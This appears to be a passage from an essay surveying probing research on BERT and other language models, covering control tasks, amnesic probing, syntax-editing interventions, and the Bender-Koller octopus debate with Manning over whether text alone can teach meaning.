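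That reading depends on dividing the gain by the full 4.48 bits, most of which are easy to predict from the words alone. BERT removes more than half of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty that fastText leaves in English. The reading also depends on the baseline, because fastText was itself trained on a large amount of text. Compared with embeddings learned only from the treebank, BERT gained in every language and on both tasks, by 0.41 bits for English part of speech and about 0.9 bits for English dependency labels.

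With perfect probes, the gain would equal I(T;S|W), the information that the sentence S adds about T once the word W is known. This quantity depends on the language and not on BERT, which is why Pimentel and colleagues say that a perfect probe teaches us about language rather than representations.

The choice between control functions and control tasks may matter less than you'd expect from the debate. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two equivalent, in theory and in experiments, provided the control is random. FastText embeddings are not random, so the result doesn't obviously apply to the comparison in the table.

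### Ease of extraction

The obvious reply is that researchers have always cared about more than the amount of information. A compressed file holds everything in the original text, but nobody can read parts of speech from it with a linear map. Hewitt and Manning found that one linear map recovers most links of a parse tree from BERT's vectors. The theorem does not contradict this finding, because the finding concerns the form of the information.

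Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and that simple probes can show whether information is in a form that later computations could use. But they do not define ease of extraction, and they warn against equating it with the number of layers in a probe. An MLP with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

The results of Pimentel and colleagues partly reflect how easily a probe could learn from each input, which codelength takes into account. In Turkish, they found a negative gain from context, which is impossible in theory because removing context cannot add information. It appeared because the BERT probe made larger errors than the fastText probe, and they had no remedy for this. The English results contain a similar reversal. A word's identity must hold at least as much information as any type-level embedding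 of it, yet the probe that received only the identity was left with 0.64 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, compared with 0.39 for the fastText probe, because it had to learn every word from the treebank.

### Information a model does not need

A model may not use a property even if that property is present and easy to extract. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They trained the encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

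For tense, they built a control dataset by keeping only the pairs in which both sentences have a past-tense main verb, which left 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help distinguish the three answers. They trained one encoder on this dataset and another on an ordinary sample of the same size, froze both, and trained probes on a separate set of past- and present-tense sentences. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs.

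One of the encoders was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. The probe recovered tense from the average of its states 82.8 per cent of the time when the encoder had been trained on past-tense pairs, and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training. Chance is 50 per cent. The gap was also small for the number of the subject (78.8 against 79.5) and of the object (75.5 against 76.1). The control data contained some errors, because the automatic tense labels agreed with those of an established probing dataset only 89 per cent of the time, but a few stray present-tense verbs are unlikely to explain a difference of 0.1 points.

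Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the encoders started with, which already reflect a verb's form. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full dataset but started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. A high score may therefore reflect the embeddings more than the task under study. Even with random embeddings, the past-tense encoder reached 63.1 per cent and its ordinary counterpart 63.8, so a little information about tense survived even when the task didn't require it.

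An artificial task showed this more clearly. Premises and hypotheses were strings of the letters a and b, and a premise implied a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c, which was irrelevant to the answer, at a random later position in a random half of the strings. The encoder solved the task perfectly, yet a separate classifier could still predict from its vectors whether a string contained a c, with 90.3 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 50.2. Attempts to suppress this information during training did not remove it. Smaller vectors held less of it, which suggests that a network with spare capacity doesn't discard irrelevant input. The theorem about BERT leads one to expect this, since the information is in the input and remains unless the network removes it.

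Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work, and their method would be hard to apply to them. Language models predict words, and tense, number and sentence structure all help with that. A control dataset for BERT would need to be a large corpus in which the property being tested never varied. Such a corpus is conceivable for tense but not for parse trees. The experiments show that a model can encode something it does not need, but they do not show that this is true of BERT's syntax.

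### Removing a property

A more direct test of use is to change the vectors and see whether the model's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from BERT-base's final vectors and measured how well the model then predicted words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions in the vector space that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did no better than guessing the most common label.

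Deleting any direction can lower accuracy, so as a comparison they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for hidden words, which BERT was trained to predict. Accuracy before any deletion was 57.0 per cent for the first three properties and 57.7 per cent for the others, whose data came from another corpus.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
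|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest evidence that the model uses encoded information comes from coarse parts of speech. Deleting this information lowered accuracy by about 24 points, compared with only 2 for random deletion. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags again and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent, above its original level. The deletion mostly affected grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners and from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns, and in some sentences the model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

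A probe found phrase boundaries with about 85 per cent accuracy, yet deleting the information about them hardly affected the model's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property would harm word prediction.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels matter for word prediction, but their evidence for this is weak. With the words masked, they report deleting 820 directions from BERT-base's vectors, which have 768 dimensions. The count exceeds 768 because it multiplies the number of labels by the number of rounds. By then nothing useful was left in the vectors, so deleting random directions did exactly as much harm. With the words visible, deleting 738 directions left an accuracy of 7.1 per cent when the directions were chosen to remove the labels and 12.3 per cent when they were random.

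The method's main weakness is that it deletes only what a linear probe can find, along with anything correlated with it. When the researchers deleted information about coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered most of it. A property may therefore survive an apparent deletion, so a small effect doesn't prove that the property is unused.

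### Editing the parse

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used structural probes to change the syntax in a vector instead of deleting it. One of their example sentences, "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", has two possible parses. With "were", the woman saw both of them falling. With "was", the sentence joins two statements, and only the dog is falling. The researchers held a distance probe fixed and adjusted BERT-large's vectors by gradient descent until the probe's distances matched one of the two parses. They then fed the altered vectors into the remaining layers.

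If BERT uses the structure that the probe finds, the parse with a joint subject should make "were" more likely. It did, and the effect was significant at several layers, including layers 6 to 14. In a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the edits shifted BERT's predictions between adverbs and words like "she" as expected. This is better evidence than any probe score that BERT's predictions depend partly on the distances Hewitt and Manning found.

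The depth probe predicted depth well, but editing through it had no consistent effect. No probe's edits consistently changed the answers of a version of BERT retrained for question answering. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this version may not use the syntax its vectors contain, but they acknowledge that the null result can't prove this. Distance probes with two or three layers had larger effects than the linear one, which counts against always preferring simple probes and gives Pimentel and colleagues some unexpected support.

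The main weakness of Tucker and colleagues' study is its narrow range of sentences. The first set had 243, all built from one template, and the second had 60. The edits could also have altered features other than syntax, although the researchers reduced this risk by using them only to steer between two legitimate readings of the same sentence.

### When the intervention learns the task

Interventions can have the same problem as probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) examines a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers train a map that rearranges the network's internal vector so that a few coordinates should correspond to one variable of the algorithm. They copy those coordinates from one input's vector into another's, reverse the map, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved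 that with an unrestricted map, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task. One of their conditions is again that no layer loses information about the input.

They tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a complex enough map, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps gave a near-perfect match only in a fully trained model. The complex maps also failed when the test sentences contained new names, so they had learned something about particular names, much as an MLP memorises the words of a control task. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the task has more to do with tracking names than with syntax.

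Sutter and colleagues say the probing literature never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Citing Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, they attribute this to the lack of an agreed account of how networks encode information. Without such an account, researchers cannot use theory to decide which probe is right.

Their result casts less doubt on the experiments on BERT, because the training differed. Sutter and colleagues trained each map to produce the output that the algorithm required, so a powerful map could learn the task. Tucker and colleagues trained their probes on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank, and didn't use BERT's predictions to train the probes or make the edits. The probes therefore can't have learned to raise the probability of "were".

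## Manning, Bender's octopus and what probes can show about meaning

Probes and interventions suggest that BERT learned syntax from text and that its predictions depend on some of it. Whether a model can learn meaning the same way is a separate question. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot. (NLU is natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.)

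### The octopus

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent it can evoke, and understanding an expression means getting from e to i. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. Bender and Koller don't choose a theory of conventional meaning, but they require it to have an interpretation, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. A corpus of text contains the expressions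 but not the intents or the interpretations.

Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages over an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he learns to predict B's replies. Later he cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk goes well because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for improvements. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so he repeats something B used to say, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks, and O cannot help when A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.

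O can listen for as long as he likes, so more text would not help him. Bender and Koller argue that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a good predictor might instead work out what situation a message describes and reply accordingly, even if the message was new.

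The argument includes a claim about what meaning is and a prediction about behaviour. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message, it produced, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models produce sensible advice for A, which counts against the prediction. But they are not a clean test, because most were trained on more than plain text. Manning (2025), in *Large Language Models in 2025*, describes a second phase of training on annotated conversations and human preferences. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form.

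### Why they accept the syntax

Bender and Koller cite Hewitt and Manning's structural probe as evidence that language models learn "aspects of linguistic formal structure". By their definitions, a parse tree is form because it relates words to other words. They also count semantic dependency graphs, a deeper kind of parse, as form, and think a model could perhaps learn them from text alone. Finding such structure in BERT is therefore compatible with their thesis.

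Bender and Koller are more sceptical of results that seem to show reasoning. On one test of argument comprehension, BERT's high score fell to chance after researchers added a partly negated copy of each example, so that the giveaway words occurred equally often with either answer. Bender and Koller recommend probing to find out whether a system succeeds for the right reasons.

They also argue that the vectors themselves could not be meanings. Vectors have no interpretation, so they are not conventional meanings, and they are not communicative intents either, because they don't suffice to build a coconut catapult.

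### What Manning argued

Manning has written about both learned syntax and meaning, but in the texts discussed here he has not used learned syntax as evidence for meaning. In *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (2020), Manning, Clark and colleagues used probing, including the structural probe, to argue that models learn much of the structure of language by predicting hidden words. The journal accepted the paper in April 2020, three months before Bender and Koller presented theirs, so it is not a reply to their octopus argument. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the debate, traces the wider dispute to a Twitter discussion in 2018.

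Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, discusses both subjects, several pages apart. He first cites the 2020 paper for the claim that models represent the syntactic structure of sentences. He later contrasts two theories of meaning. In one, a word means the things in the world it describes. In the other, which is common in language processing, its meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. He notes that some people deny that the second is a theory of meaning at all, citing Bender and Koller. He disagrees with them, but he mentions neither the octopus nor any probe.

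Manning proposes that a word's meaning comes from a network of connections to objects and other words, and that meaning comes in degrees. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has some idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one has a richer idea. Someone who has only been told that this Indian instrument resembles an oboe still connects the word with India, reeds and music. Manning concludes that there can be "no doubt" that language models learn meanings, though he calls their word meanings "often very incomplete" and wants to add other sensory data.

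That conclusion depends on the definition, not on an experiment. Manning also narrows the definition when he turns to language models. He first counts connections to objects as well as to words, but then speaks only of connections between linguistic forms. Under the broader definition, a model trained on text has part of the network of connections, which fits his remark about incompleteness.

In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York magazine profile of Bender, Weil (2023) reports Manning's objection to the theory behind the octopus. Manning called the view that words need referents a "standard 20th-century philosophy-of-language position", which he considered narrow but not completely invalid. He did not appeal to probing, and said his case was not "a very formal argument". Weil credits him with the definition of meaning as a description of contexts, but in his 2022 essay Manning presents that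 as the field's existing view and proposes something broader.

In a 2025 talk, Manning made both stronger and more critical remarks about language models than before. He said that scale had produced what looks like "a machine that understands language!", but also that models "don't understand well what they read", citing errors by legal research tools. He listed better world models among the breakthroughs still needed. He did not discuss probes or Bender in the talk.

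### From parse trees to meaning

A reader could still join the two halves of Manning's essay into a single argument:

1. A linear probe recovers most of the links in a parse tree from BERT's vectors.
2. BERT's training put much of this structure there, so the probe did not learn it all from its own examples.
3. BERT learned from text alone, so text alone can teach syntax.
4. The links in a parse tree are among the connections that make up meaning.
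5. A system that has learned such connections has learned some meaning, even if nothing ties them to the world or to speakers' intentions.
6. Text alone can therefore teach some meaning.

Probing supports the first three steps. The first is a measurement. Comparisons with untrained networks support the second, and control tasks limit how much of the result can be attributed to the probe itself. The third follows from the second, and Bender and Koller accept that it is at least possible.

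Step 4 needs a theory of meaning, and even Manning's doesn't clearly support it. His example connects "shehnai" to reeds and India, whereas a parse tree connects the words within one sentence. "The shehnai wailed" and "the kettle wailed" have the same tree. The probes that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested recovered part of the tree even from sentences full of invented words, which have no conventional meaning.

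The two sides disagree at step 5, over whether meaning consists of connections among words or requires a link to the world and to speakers' intentions. On the first view, a model can acquire some meaning from text. On the second, the connections it learns only reflect meaning. A perfect UUAS would not favour either theory. Proof that BERT uses its parse trees would not either, because a model could use grammar to choose between "was" and "were" without knowing what a dog is.

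### Bender's answer

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper already contains a reply to Manning's shehnai example. It repeats an argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that someone who knows no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary. A person who hears that a shehnai is like an oboe can connect the description to instruments they have seen or heard, while a language model can connect "oboe" only to other words. Manning's example shows that people can extend what they know through text, but not that a learner could start from text alone.

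Bender and Koller also reject the idea that "meaning is use" supports learning meaning from a corpus. They read the slogan, often attributed to Wittgenstein, as referring to people using language to convey intents to one another. Weil reports that at a conference panel in July 2022, Bender described language as speakers working together "with joint attention" towards agreement on what they had communicated. Manning replied that facial expressions and gestures add only "marginal" information.

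Bender and Manning also disagreed about how children learn language. Bender said that they learn it in their relationships with caregivers, while Manning compared their learning to a language model's self-supervision. The 2020 paper cites evidence for Bender's side. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and toddlers learned a new word from a person attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. This evidence about children doesn't settle what a different kind of learner could extract from billions of words.

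Bender has not changed her position. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) wrote that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, but that this is "nothing like understanding". The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes her debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classes large language models as "synthetic media generating machines".

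### Probing for the situation a text describes

Some researchers have used probes to look for content instead. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether a model's vectors encode consequences that the text leaves unstated. For example, if a chest contains only a key and "you pick up the key", the chest is now empty. They offered their experiments as a response to Bender and Koller.

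They took BART and T5, two transformers already trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on two kinds of stories. In Alchemy, people give instructions to pour, drain and mix coloured liquids in beakers. TextWorld is a text game with rooms, containers and objects. The researchers then froze each model and trained a linear probe to classify facts about the final situation as true, false or, in TextWorld, unknown. In the table, "object" is the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects) for which the probe got every fact right, and "situation" is the percentage of texts for which it got everything right.

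| Input or baseline | Alchemy: object | Alchemy: situation | TextWorld: object | TextWorld: situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained on the stories only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

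The scores for single objects are less impressive when compared with the baselines. In Alchemy, T5 scores only 10.6 points higher than a network with random weights. The gap for whole situations in TextWorld, 53.8 against 11.3, is better evidence. Most of the advantage comes from earlier training on ordinary text, since models trained only on the stories did little better than random ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a probe could read one object's state from the words for another, and compared this to a control task. In Alchemy, the probe barely beat guessing each beaker's most common final state. In TextWorld, T5's score fell only from 94.6 to 93.2, so the information there is spread across the text.

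To test whether the models use this information, the researchers took two versions of an Alchemy story, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker from the story that emptied it into the other story. The combined vectors should then represent two empty beakers, which neither story had described. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the unmixed versions. For BART, the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 per cent.

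This result counts against the claim that O could only memorise replies, because the models' output depended on a situation encoded in their vectors. Li and colleagues claim only to have found meaning in a "narrow sense". They note that the coconut catapult involves a far richer world than a few beakers, and that even T5 got many simple situations wrong.

### Probing for what a program does

Programs have an exact semantics, which makes the question easier to pose. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a model trained on Java code alone, without sample inputs and outputs, could not learn to execute it. Colleagues pointed out that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller granted that a system might learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped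 it to identify and interpret them.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. The programs used five commands, which turn the robot left or right, move it forward, or put down or pick up a marker. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, but never the grids in between. The model was trained only to predict the next symbol, yet given new pairs of grids it wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

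While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard probed its vectors for the robot's current direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They combined the three accuracies into one score, which was 63.2 for a linear probe and 82.3 for a two-layer MLP. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

Jin and Rinard tested the objection that the vectors contain only a list of the commands so far, and that the probe learned from its training examples to execute them. An ordinary control task can't test this, because random labels would also destroy the way the commands combine. They instead changed what the commands do. In the "flip" version, "turn right" turns the robot left and vice versa. In the "adversarial" version, every command does something different. They traced the same programs under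 the new rules and trained new probes on the original vectors. If the vectors held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the old ones.

| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, 1 layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, 2 layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the model represents the original semantics. The flip comparison is fairer than the adversarial one because the adversarial rules add more to track. They make the two marker commands turn the robot, whereas under the original rules those commands leave all three probed features unchanged. The flip rules lowered the scores by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, which suggests that the stronger probes did much of the computation themselves. The prompt could also have helped the original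 probes, because it shows where the robot ends up under the original rules but not under the new ones.

Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model encodes what it "intends" to write next, but the evidence for this is weak. Their best probe scored 77.3 when predicting the robot's state two commands ahead, compared with 75.6 for a baseline of assuming the current state would not change. The probe scored below the baseline when predicting one command ahead.

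### What each side could accept

Bender could accept these results without giving up her definition of meaning. The Karel model saw inputs and outputs with every program, so its text contained samples of the relation that Bender and Koller call the meaning of a program. In both studies, the probe's training labels linked the vectors to situations, and on her account the vectors lack that interpretation themselves. A model that tracks which beaker is empty might still be unable to identify an actual beaker. However, she would have to drop the memorisation argument. She would also have to drop the condition that developers must equip a system to interpret tests, because Jin and Rinard's model received no such help.

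These studies are more relevant to Manning's theory than parse trees are, because they concern connections such as the one between draining a beaker and its being empty. He could treat the poor scores on whole situations as the incompleteness he described. But neither study tests connections to objects outside text, which his definition also includes. Bender and Koller grant that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", though they call it an incomplete reflection. Both sides therefore accept that a model can learn something about meaning from text, but they disagree over whether an incomplete network of connections is already meaning.

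Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments comes closer to testing this. A system learns from English text and, separately, from photographs with no captions, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They hold that it could not, because nothing in its training connects the words with the pictures. Jin and Rinard cite a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words in a geometry that matches a map of human colour perception. If such matches were detailed enough, a system might align words with images without captions, which would challenge the claim about reference but would not show that the system could recover what a speaker intends.
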